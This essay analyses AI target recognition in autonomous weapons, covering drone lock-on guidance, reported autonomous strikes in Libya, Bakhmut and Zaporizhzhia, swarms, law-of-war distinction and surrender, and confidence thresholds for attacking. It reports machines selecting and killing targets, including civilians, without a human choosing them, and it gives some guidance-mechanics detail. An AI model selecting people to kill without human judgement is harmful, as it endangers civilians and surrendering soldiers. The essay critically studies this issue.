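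$$a = N V \dot\lambda,$$

where $V$ is the closing speed, $\dot\lambda$ is the rate at which the angle changes, and $N$ is usually between 3 and 5. The rule works against a moving truck without predicting where the driver wants to go.

*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives a typical lock range of 300 to 500 m for the Hornet, an American-made winged loitering munition that Ukraine uses against trucks far behind the front. At 500 m, the camera in the earlier example would let a person recognise the class of a vehicle about 97% of the time. In good conditions, a person can therefore do the hardest part of the job before the weapon locks on. Ukraine's LITAVR interceptor, which attacks other drones, can lock on at up to 2 km in good weather. That is plausible because its target usually has only sky behind it.

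A lock can break when smoke or a tree hides the target, or when the software switches to a similar object. If the radio link still works, the pilot can select the target again. If not, the drone must rely on its last estimate of the target's position and movement. A Hornet diving at its top speed of 200 km/h covers 500 m in 9 seconds. If it loses a truck travelling at 60 km/h for the last 2 seconds and aims at the place where it last saw the truck, it will miss by about 33 m. If the software instead assumes the truck keeps a constant speed, the drone may still hit, but it could strike 10 m too far ahead if the driver brakes hard.

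Shumlianskyi, who relied on Russian examinations of wreckage and on media reports, describes Hornets that missed their targets because the automatic dive did not allow for small obstacles or could not turn sharply enough. He also mentions Hornets that switched from a vehicle to infantry, and suggests that soldiers may be on the drone's list of priority targets. The operator could also have chosen to switch, or the drone could have made a tracking error, and the wreckage is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

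There is good evidence that target locks survive jamming. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which stayed on its target after losing its signal. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex describes a strike 20 km away on what looked like a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said.

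Fibre-optic drones solve the same problem without on-board recognition. They unwind a thin cable as they fly, and GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* notes that they are much harder to detect or jam because they do not use radio. The pilot sees the target until impact. The cable limits range and can snag, but the drones' popularity suggests that armies wanted a reliable link to a human as much as they wanted machine vision.

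### How much a lock improves the hit rate

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. Of nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, Bondar could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000. Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported an announcement that Ukraine would receive 33,000 AI-guided strike kits. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, citing a defence source, that by September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range ones.

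The best-known hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Bondar's 2025 report for CSIS. It gives success rates of 10% to 20% under manual control and 70% to 80% with autonomous navigation. If each drone's result were independent, a unit would need 15 drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit at a 15% hit rate, but only two at 75%. These figures did not come from a controlled trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software.

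Jakub Jajcay, who was not selling guidance modules, served as a Slovak volunteer in a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025. In an essay for War on the Rocks, he wrote that 43% of his team's flights hit the intended target. The rate was between 20% and 30% if he included missions that the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming. A maker can report a tripling by comparing 75% with the lower figure, but less than a doubling by comparing it with the higher one.

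The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, advertises that its $50 module raises the success rate of attacks by up to four times. That is possible only where fewer than about a quarter of attacks succeeded before, so it cannot apply to a team like Jajcay's on the flights it actually made. The company has an interest in quoting its best case, but the claim could still be true for units that face heavy jamming.

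UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor drones in 2026. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, and the figure appears in a photo caption with no source and no rate for interceptors without AI. The figure is for attacks on aircraft, so it is not comparable to Bondar's figures for ground targets. No independent comparison for 2026 appears to be public.

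A large improvement is nevertheless believable, because a lock can raise the hit rate without recognising anything new. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 70% of attacks, and the drone hits 60% of the time when control lasts. If every jammed attack misses, the overall hit rate is 18%. If a lock lets nine in ten of the jammed attacks continue as though control had lasted, the rate rises to about 56%. This gain comes entirely from removing the need for the radio link, so high hit rates are poor evidence that drones can tell targets apart.

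### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Libya reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries a camera and an explosive charge. Newspapers soon described the report as the first record of a killer robot attacking people.

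According to the panel, the weapons' users had programmed them to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". This is good evidence that Kargu-2 drones were in Libya and that the panel believed they could attack independently. But the panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, and it did not say that one had killed anybody. It published no software records or video that could show whether either had happened.

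The description is also ambiguous. A drone can follow a target without a data connection after an operator has selected the target. The word "find" suggests that the drone searches for targets itself, but the panel did not explain how it knew this. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had reason to deny autonomy after the bad publicity, just as it had reason to advertise it earlier. An autonomous attack in Libya therefore remains possible but unproven.

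### Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, gave New Scientist a more specific account in June 2026. He said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to their operators. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of drones operating in this way. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

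UNITED24 calls his statements the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the test as a one-off, and the journal's later *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treats it as unconfirmed. If the account is accurate, the drones used a version of zone defence to attack. The operators assumed that everyone in the area was an enemy, so the software had to detect people and vehicles but did not have to tell one side from the other. Nobody watched the drones' video, so the later inspection could show what they had hit but not what they had overlooked.

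Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, UNITED24 reports. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on Crimea, a drone that chooses targets without a radio link. According to the interview, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, nobody had yet mass-produced the drone.

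The best-documented Russian case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated it with Ukrainian officials and drone specialists, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises why they think the drones were autonomous. The drones, a cheap winged type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers that held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

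Operators apparently sent the drone to a petrol station to pick out a target there, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of its target. Bondar called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

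No single clue proves this. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates also needs no antenna, and the same computer could be used only for navigation. The list of target types is stronger evidence, because a drone that doesn't look for targets wouldn't need one. But Meduza notes that the New York Times showed only the remains of two other drones, not the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. A crash near a building also doesn't show whether the camera had recognised a tank first.

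If the reconstruction is right, the Molniya combined two of the older shortcuts. It compared the ground with stored images to reach a place that a person had chosen, then looked for a kind of object that is common there. Searching where targets are common makes a mediocre recogniser's reports much more reliable. When one in ten candidate objects was a real target, a single report from the drone at the hedge was right 47% of the time. If half had been real targets, it would have been right 89% of the time. But software trained only to find propane tanks would not report the people standing beside them.

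Russia seems to be extending the technology to larger weapons. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same Nvidia module in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, says that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but she does not say that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. She also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate their camera guidance. Daylight attacks would suit that purpose, though they also frighten people.

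The Hornet is harder to classify. Shumlianskyi says that the software marks possible targets on the screen and the operator decides which to attack. Rozouvan cites a reference work that says the drone detects, tracks and engages targets autonomously. Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, said in July that the Hornet's makers had left the choice of target entirely to computer code (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). In October he dismissed the drone's "smart AI" as preset navigation and recognition algorithms (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). Both statements could be true, since a preset algorithm can choose a target, but Kuzyakin was criticizing an enemy weapon. The operator's role when the link is down is not public.

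Before the July attack, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon could yet navigate, detect, select and strike by itself. The Molniya appears to have done most of that, though over a short distance and for a narrow class of objects. As of December 2026, both sides routinely use weapons that follow a target an operator has chosen. Weapons that select targets without an operator have been tested in combat, and Russia may have gone beyond testing, but no reliable count of such attacks exists.

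### Planners, swarms and printed labels

No fielded weapon is publicly known to combine a planner trained in games with its own target recognition. Helsing's Centaur came close in the Gripen, but it had outside help, faced a single known opponent and used a simulated missile. Wood and colleagues describe several aircraft that could eventually carry out whole missions, including Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and Turkey's Kizilelma. These are still in development, and most are meant to fly under a human pilot's direction.

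Swarms are another route, because game-trained agents are good at problems like dividing targets among many drones. The US Army and DARPA explored this in SESU, a programme that simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with large numbers of autonomous drones and ground robots. An earlier article in Breaking Defense reported that the software could organise itself and deal with targets in a radically simplified simulation, but not yet in the real world. People kept interrupting it, which one expert on the programme saw as a dangerous delay. On a battlefield, those interruptions may be the only check on a false report, though they look like pure delay in a simulation that identifies every target correctly.

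DARPA also tested real swarms in a programme called OFFSET, which ended in 2021. In its final exercises, one person could supervise more than 100 drones and ground robots as they searched a mock town. The vehicles were unarmed, and the organisers marked many of the objects they had to find with AprilTags, printed black-and-white squares that a camera can read like a barcode. The tags were a sensible way to test coordination, but they labelled objects for the vehicles, as a game engine would have done.

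Something similar may have happened in combat. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian specialists who saw these drones flying in groups noticed that their wings had different colours, and thought the colours helped the drones recognise one another by camera. An army can paint only its own drones, not the enemy's, to make them easy to recognise.

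The best-documented armed swarms use software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used it more than 100 times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two that dropped bombs. The drones coordinated when each would strike, while people chose the target area and decided whether to attack. Larger swarms would make that supervision harder. Wood and colleagues point out that designers also have to decide what an armed drone should do when it loses contact with its swarm.

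## What the law of war requires a weapon to recognise

People who launch a swarm must still obey the law of war after they lose contact with it. Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, points out in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that these duties apply to people, who cannot delegate them to machines. When a weapon picks its own targets, its users can comply only if it recognises whatever the law protects, or if nothing protected is within its reach.

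The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but must still follow the rules on distinction and proportionality, which are also customary law.

### The rules as recognition tasks

*Distinction* requires armies to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives most weight to the ban on indiscriminate attacks when it discusses autonomous weapons. These attacks include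 any made with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

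The law of war also forbids attacking soldiers who are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly wounded or ill to fight back. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. A pilot who parachutes from an aircraft in distress is protected on the way down, but a paratrooper is not.

The treaty requires attackers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use.

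| Task | What sensors can show | What else the decision requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a type of vehicle | Shape, heat, radar echoes | Whose vehicle it is |
| Recognising a fighter by a weapon | A human figure and a rifle | Whether the person belongs to an armed force or group |
| Recognising a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities | Digging, carrying, driving | The purpose of the act, and whether it is still going on |
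| Recognising a surrender | Raised hands, a white flag | Whether the person means it |
| Estimating civilian harm and weighing it | People and buildings in view | People out of view, and the military value of the attack |

Tasks lower in the table are generally harder because their answers depend less on what a camera can record. There are exceptions, such as surrenders that are easy to see.

### Seeing a rifle and judging its owner

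A soldier, a farmer and a police officer may all carry the same rifle. Suppose a drone recognises rifles perfectly, and a fifth of the men in a valley are fighters, all carrying rifles. If half of the other men also carry rifles to guard their animals, the chance that a man with a rifle is a fighter is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%. If only one in a hundred of the others carries a rifle, the chance is 96%. The difference comes entirely from local custom. A soldier who has spent a month in the valley may know that custom, but the drone's software will account for it only if somebody supplies the information.

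The police officer's status may depend on whether the government has formally incorporated the armed police force into its armed forces. If it has, the treaty requires it to notify the enemy. Civil defence workers may carry light weapons to keep order or defend themselves without losing their protection. A wounded soldier lying beside his rifle may also be protected, though he might look like a sniper from above.

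*Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British non-profit Article 36, argues that detecting a firearm would not make its holder a valid target, even in combination with clothing, gestures or location. That seems right for the valley, but it may be too strict for a uniformed soldier firing from a trench, where the same clues would convince any reasonable attacker.

Objects raise the same problem. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia apparently looked for things such as propane tanks. A perfect detector could confirm that an object was a propane tank, but not that the tank supplied the army. Protective signs help only when they are present. A blue triangle on an orange ground marks civil defence, and three orange circles mark a dam or nuclear power station, but a dam without the circles has just as much protection.

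Lawyers can disagree about a person's status even when they know all the facts. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) holds that armies may attack any member of an organised armed group, apart from medical and religious staff. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would allow attacks only on members with a continuous combat role, which would presumably spare a full-time cook. Schmitt and Schauss also describe someone digging a hole beside a road, perhaps to plant a bomb. A sharper image might reveal the bomb, but it would not settle the legal dispute over how long before and after planting it the person may be attacked.

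### Sharkey's three missing components

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, called for a ban on autonomous killing by robots. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he argued that robots lacked three things needed to apply the principle of distinction. The first was adequate sensors, since the ones they had might detect that something was human but not much else. The second was a definition of a civilian that programmers could turn into code, because the 1977 treaty defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The third was common sense and an awareness of the battlefield.

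He thought machines might gain some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, "within the next fifty years". Today's detectors and general-purpose models show that this was much too pessimistic, even though they make errors in unfamiliar places.

Neural networks learn from labelled examples, so the lack of a written definition matters less than it did, but what they learn depends on how people label those examples. If annotators mark every man with a rifle as a fighter, the network will learn to find men with rifles. To label the pictures correctly, annotators would need to know who each man was, which the pictures often don't show.

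Common sense has improved most. A large model can work out that a man with a rifle among sheep is probably a shepherd. But a small drone cannot carry a model that large, and even a large model can only guess at facts it has not been given.

Sharkey's criticism of the roboticist Ronald Arkin has held up better. Arkin was convinced that robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers, and proposed software to govern their use of force. Sharkey objected that this software relied entirely on information from other systems that nobody had developed. By itself, he said, it could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". Like AlphaStar, Arkin's software needed something else to supply the list of what was present.

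### Sparrow on surrender

The philosopher Robert Sparrow credited machines with much more ability in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), accepting that existing systems could tell a tank from civilian cars and trucks. He also suggested finding enemy troops by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a firearm. This rule would also pick out the armed farmers in the valley. But Sparrow's main argument, which is ethical rather than legal, is that a machine could identify every soldier correctly and still attack those who were surrendering.

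To recognise a surrender, a weapon has to detect actions such as dropping rifles, leaving cover and raising hands. These signals vary between countries and types of unit, so the weapon has to infer what the people intend. It also has to judge whether the surrender is genuine. If it spared everyone with raised hands, soldiers could raise their hands whenever it appeared and go back to fighting when it left.

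The treaty bans perfidy, which includes feigning surrender or civilian status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses. An enemy may therefore lawfully fool a recogniser about where the tanks are, but not about who has stopped fighting. People break this rule, so a weapon can't rely on it.

Surrender is much easier to recognise in some kinds of fighting than in others. According to Sparrow, tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and wait on or beside the vehicle, which a machine might learn to spot. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. Fighter aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender, so the problem of recognising it hardly arises. Surrender is hardest to recognise when infantry are fighting in towns or jungle.

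Sparrow considers giving troops radio beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal. Ships and tanks could carry them, but insurgents probably would not, and a soldier who had lost his beacon might be unable to surrender. Jamming, which is common in Ukraine, could also drown out the signal.

How much a weapon needs to recognise depends on how long it acts alone. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo. The person who fires it checks the target first, and if the ship surrenders while the torpedo is on its way, the result is a tragedy but not a war crime. A drone that locks on to a truck 500 m away and hits it nine seconds later fits this description. A weapon on a "long leash" might search a wide area for hours, and then nobody has checked whether the particular people it attacks have surrendered. Sparrow thinks this may come close to ordering that there be no survivors,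 which the law prohibits. The answer depends on whether armies must preserve the enemy's chance to surrender or merely avoid denying it on purpose.

### Lawful weapons and unlawful uses

Many lawyers think that such arguments condemn a weapon for what it would do in the wrong place. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, separate weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful ones. In 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at targets in cities, but Iraq could have lawfully fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes. It would need limits on where it could go and probably on how long it could operate, since few places stay empty of civilians. A weapon designed to hunt people in cities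 would be unlawful in itself unless it could tell civilians from combatants.

Schmitt and Thurnher also point out that people make terrible mistakes. In 1994, American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after a close visual pass. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Crews that fire missiles at targets beyond visual range can't read anyone's intentions either, but nobody calls those missiles unlawful for that reason.

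Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the law may not require more of machines than of people. Sparrow is less sure that human performance should set the moral standard. The standard could be what soldiers actually do, what they would do if they made every reasonable effort, or something close to perfection. He doesn't choose between these, but sees no reason why the limits of human perception should set the standard. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, expect that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do in at least some combat situations. If so, the duty to take precautions could favour using them. Today it may count against them, because it rules out an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job equally well with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator.

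The desert example deals well with the risk to civilians but only partly with the risk to soldiers, who can be wounded or surrender anywhere. It works for a tank formation partly because a crew's surrender is fairly easy to see. It works less well for the ten quadcopters that reportedly flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut. Even if no civilians were there, software that attacked everyone it saw would have attacked a wounded man or one with his hands up.

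Trumbull shows how users can compensate for a recogniser's errors. He imagines a drone that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one in ten school buses for them. Its operators could fly it only at night, when the buses are almost certainly empty, keep it at least 500 feet from schools, and fit a smaller warhead where civilians might be near a real target.

These limits would greatly reduce the danger to children, although an empty bus is still a civilian object. They work because testers had discovered that the drone mistakes buses for armoured vehicles. If it also mistakes combine harvesters for armoured vehicles, but has never been tested on them, nobody will know to keep it away from farms. Trumbull himself warns that such systems may perform differently in new surroundings.

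### Weighing civilian harm

Proportionality requires estimating the civilian harm and the military advantage expected from an attack, then comparing them. Armies already have a method for estimating civilian harm, based on the weapon's accuracy and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming a weapon to make this estimate. The result still depends on good inputs, and a camera that counts people in a street will miss those in the cellars.

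Sharkey calls reducing the harm from a given attack the "easy" proportionality problem. His example is a strike near a school with 200 children, where software picks a bomb that kills 50 instead of all 200. The "hard" problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Under the law, proportionality depends on the harm that planners reasonably expected, so a sensor that misses people can make an excessive attack look acceptable. Whether the attack is lawful then depends partly on whether the planners had good reason to trust the sensor.

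The military advantage is even harder to perceive, because it changes as the war goes on. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying the same tank far from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that commanders could set in advance a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target. They think a limit of one civilian per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. However, they doubt that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage well by themselves, and expect people to keep making the proportionality decision. Sharkey similarly wants responsible commanders to make that decision.

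### A threshold for doubt

Suppose a weapon has to choose between attacking and holding fire. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is lawful, $W$ the cost of a wrongful attack and $M$ the cost of missing a lawful one. The expected cost is $(1-p)W$ for attacking and $pM$ for holding fire, so attacking is better only if

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}.$$

If a wrongful attack counts as 99 times worse than a missed lawful one, the threshold for attacking is a 99% probability that the target is lawful. If a wrongful attack counts as nine times worse, the threshold falls to 90%.

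The drone at the hedge would fall just short of 99% even after three independent reports of a tank. A drone above the threshold may still have to look again, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

Schmitt and Schauss arrive at a similar formula from the law. They compare the value of the attack's desired effect, $V_{DE}$, with the value of the harm from a mistaken attack, $V_{UH}$, and multiply each by its probability. If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a lawful target and a civilian one, their inequality reduces to

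$$p > \frac{V_{UH}}{V_{UH} + N\,V_{DE}},$$

where $N$ is the degree to which destroying the target produces the desired effect. With $V_{UH}$ at 99, an ordinary fighter worth 1 gives the 99% threshold again if $N$ is 1. A commander worth 10 lowers it to 91%. If the enemy can replace the commander quickly, so that $N$ is only 0.5, it rises to 95%.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can put exact numbers on these values. The diplomats who drafted the 1977 treaty debated the rule on doubt but did not settle how much certainty it requires. Britain presumes civilian status only in cases of "substantial doubt". The ICRC wants attackers to consider the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. A guard facing a truck speeding towards a checkpoint cannot wait for the certainty expected of an analyst who has watched a house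 for a week.

There is also a moral objection to requiring less certainty for more valuable targets. Taken literally, the formula would let an army attack a suspected commander assigned a value of 200 at a 33% probability that the person was a lawful target, when the person was probably a civilian. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, would require at least a reasonable belief, backed by decisive evidence, that the person is a lawful target. He would also require much more certainty for less valuable targets, because he considers killing an innocent person worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. His approach seems closer to the presumption of civilian status than a pure comparison of harms is.

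Software that decides when to attack needs a threshold, even if its designers never call it a legal standard. Schmitt and Thurnher accept this and imagine commanders setting the threshold before launch or adjusting it during the mission. They want the weapon to hold fire whenever a reasonable attacker with the same information would. That gives commanders a way to choose the threshold, but it doesn't make the weapon's probability estimates correct.

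### When 99% does not mean 99%

A recogniser is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 99 of every 100 reports made with 99% confidence are correct. Suppose that only 90 are. Attacking on all 100 reports then causes ten wrongful attacks, which are as bad as 990 missed targets if each wrongful attack counts 99 times as much as a missed target. Holding fire every time would miss only 90 targets, so attacking is 11 times worse than never firing, even though every report meets the weapon's confidence threshold.

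Such an error is plausible, since the classifier described earlier gave a combine harvester a 98% probability of being a tank. If tests show that only 90% of a system's "99%" reports are correct, engineers can relabel those reports as 90%, but the correction may not hold in another place or season. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the "99%" reports are wrong, testers would need about 300 independent reports with no errors, and they would have to repeat the test when conditions changed.

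People also misjudge how certain they are, as the crew of the Vincennes did. But if a weapon's software calculates confidence wrongly, the same mistake can occur in every weapon that runs it.

Testers can check whether a weapon distinguishes tanks from harvesters by parking real ones in a field. Its ability to recognise people's legal status is much harder to test. Actors can carry rifles or raise their hands, but they can't show how often armed men in a particular valley are farmers, or how often people there only pretend to surrender. Records of real attacks may not help either, because even after a strike it may be unclear whether a man digging beside the road was planting a bomb or mending a drain.

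## What the perception gap means for regulating autonomous weapons

Governments have to decide which autonomous weapons to allow before anyone can measure how well such weapons recognise an armed farmer or a surrendering soldier. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the United Nations and the ICRC want a treaty banning weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. The United States prefers voluntary rules, and Russia contends that existing law is enough. Poor recognition supports only some of the arguments for a treaty, and the others would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified a target.

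### Unreliable recognition and existing law

Unlike someone firing a rifle, a person who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target. They choose an area, a period and a description of the target, and whatever matches that description triggers the attack. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), commanders must therefore judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before they activate the weapon. If its software reports one tractor in ten as a tank, they have to consider that it may attack tractors. They can't judge lawfulness in an area full of hedges if nobody has measured how often the software misidentifies objects behind them.

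Opponents of a treaty reply that the law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC largely agrees. It says using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing", and it thinks existing law probably prohibits some swarms and some weapons that keep learning after launch. It still wants a treaty because governments disagree about what limits the existing rules impose.

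There is also a gap between the rule on weapons and the rule on attacks. An army could lawfully buy a drone with poor recognition for use in an empty desert and later send it to a town. Only the commander's judgement about that attack would then protect the people who live there, and the commander may be relying on error rates measured in the desert.

Landmines are the best evidence that general rules can be too weak. A pressure plate cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, and mines injured large numbers of civilians even though the law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks. Governments added special rules in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, with requirements such as fencing and monitoring minefields. A year later, most of them decided that careful use was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines. The comparison is limited because a mine can remain active for decades, while a small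 drone's battery lasts less than an hour.

The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions offers a different precedent. It bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts some that carry fewer than ten, provided that each bomb can detect and engage a single target object and can disable itself electronically. Better sensing therefore helped make a weapon acceptable. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons could propose a similar standard for recognition. But a bomb can meet the treaty's detection requirement by detecting a vehicle without establishing whose it is.

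### Comparing machines with people

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist whom Sharkey criticised, thinks a ban could eventually lead to more civilian deaths. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots could come to behave better than soldiers because they feel no fear or anger, can combine information from many sensors quickly and don't have to protect themselves. He has supported a moratorium until machines are good enough, but not a permanent ban.

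The point about self-protection fits the earlier threshold for attacking, $W/(W+M)$, which was 99% when a wrongful attack was 99 times as bad as a missed target. A soldier who waits might die. If that risk makes a missed target ten times as bad as before, the threshold falls to about 91%. An army can accept losing a drone, so it can require more certainty before one attacks. But nothing forces it to do so, and a drone low on battery may also have little time to wait.

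People make mistakes too. Friendly fire killed 35 of the roughly 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, nearly a quarter. That share was large because the Iraqi army killed few Americans. It can't be converted into an error rate, since nobody recorded how many times soldiers identified a vehicle correctly and held fire.

Individual cases are more informative because they show what went wrong. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a Taliban-held building and picked the hospital because it seemed to match the description. The charity had given the hospital's coordinates to American forces, but the list of protected sites was not loaded on the aircraft. Software that compared the aim point with that list could have raised an alarm without recognising anything in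 the image.

On 29 August 2021, American drone operators followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, concluded that it carried a bomb, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Better vision would probably not have helped, because the operators had tracked the car well but misunderstood what its driver, an aid worker, was doing, and mistook containers of water for explosives. A machine trained on the judgements of such operators could learn to make the same mistake.

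The Kunduz strike supports Arkin's view that machines can prevent human errors, but a warning system on a crewed aircraft would do that without selecting targets. Showing that an autonomous weapon is safer than a soldier would take far more evidence. If soldiers misidentified 1% of the objects they decided to attack and a machine misidentified 0.5%, a trial would need about 4,700 attack decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply only to similar places and targets.

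The ICRC notes in its advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that promoters of new weapons often promise greater precision, but the most technologically advanced wars of recent years have brought widespread devastation. This is a fair warning against trusting the promise, but it doesn't show that machines identify targets worse than people do, since an army with accurate weapons can still choose to attack a city heavily.

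The objection that autonomous weapons recognize targets poorly will therefore weaken at different times for different targets. It is already fairly weak for a transmitting radar or a warship far from shipping lanes. It will last much longer for a man digging beside a road, because even people with a clear view of him disagree about whether he is a combatant.

### Killing by machine as a wrong in itself

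Toby Walsh's objections to AI in war did not depend on how well a machine sees, and some of the UN's don't either. In August 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called machines targeting people on their own a "moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. An ICRC expert quoted by JURIST said such weapons reduce human life to data and sensor operations. On this view, even when a machine classifies a target correctly, the person about to die is owed the attention of another person who could decide to spare them.

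A person decides to launch every autonomous weapon, as the ICRC stresses when it explains who is legally responsible, but that decision is more general than an artillery officer's. An operator who launches a weapon against "enemy soldiers" accepts that anyone who fits the profile may die, without deciding that a particular soldier should. Artillery crews rarely see the people they kill either, and the officer often knows just as little about them, but the officer at least chooses the place and time of the strike.

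If a machine would kill two civilians where soldiers would kill ten, refusing on principle to use it would mean eight more civilian deaths. People who hold that killing by machine is always wrong have to accept those deaths or argue that the choice will never really arise. On today's evidence they don't have to do either, because nobody has shown that machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.

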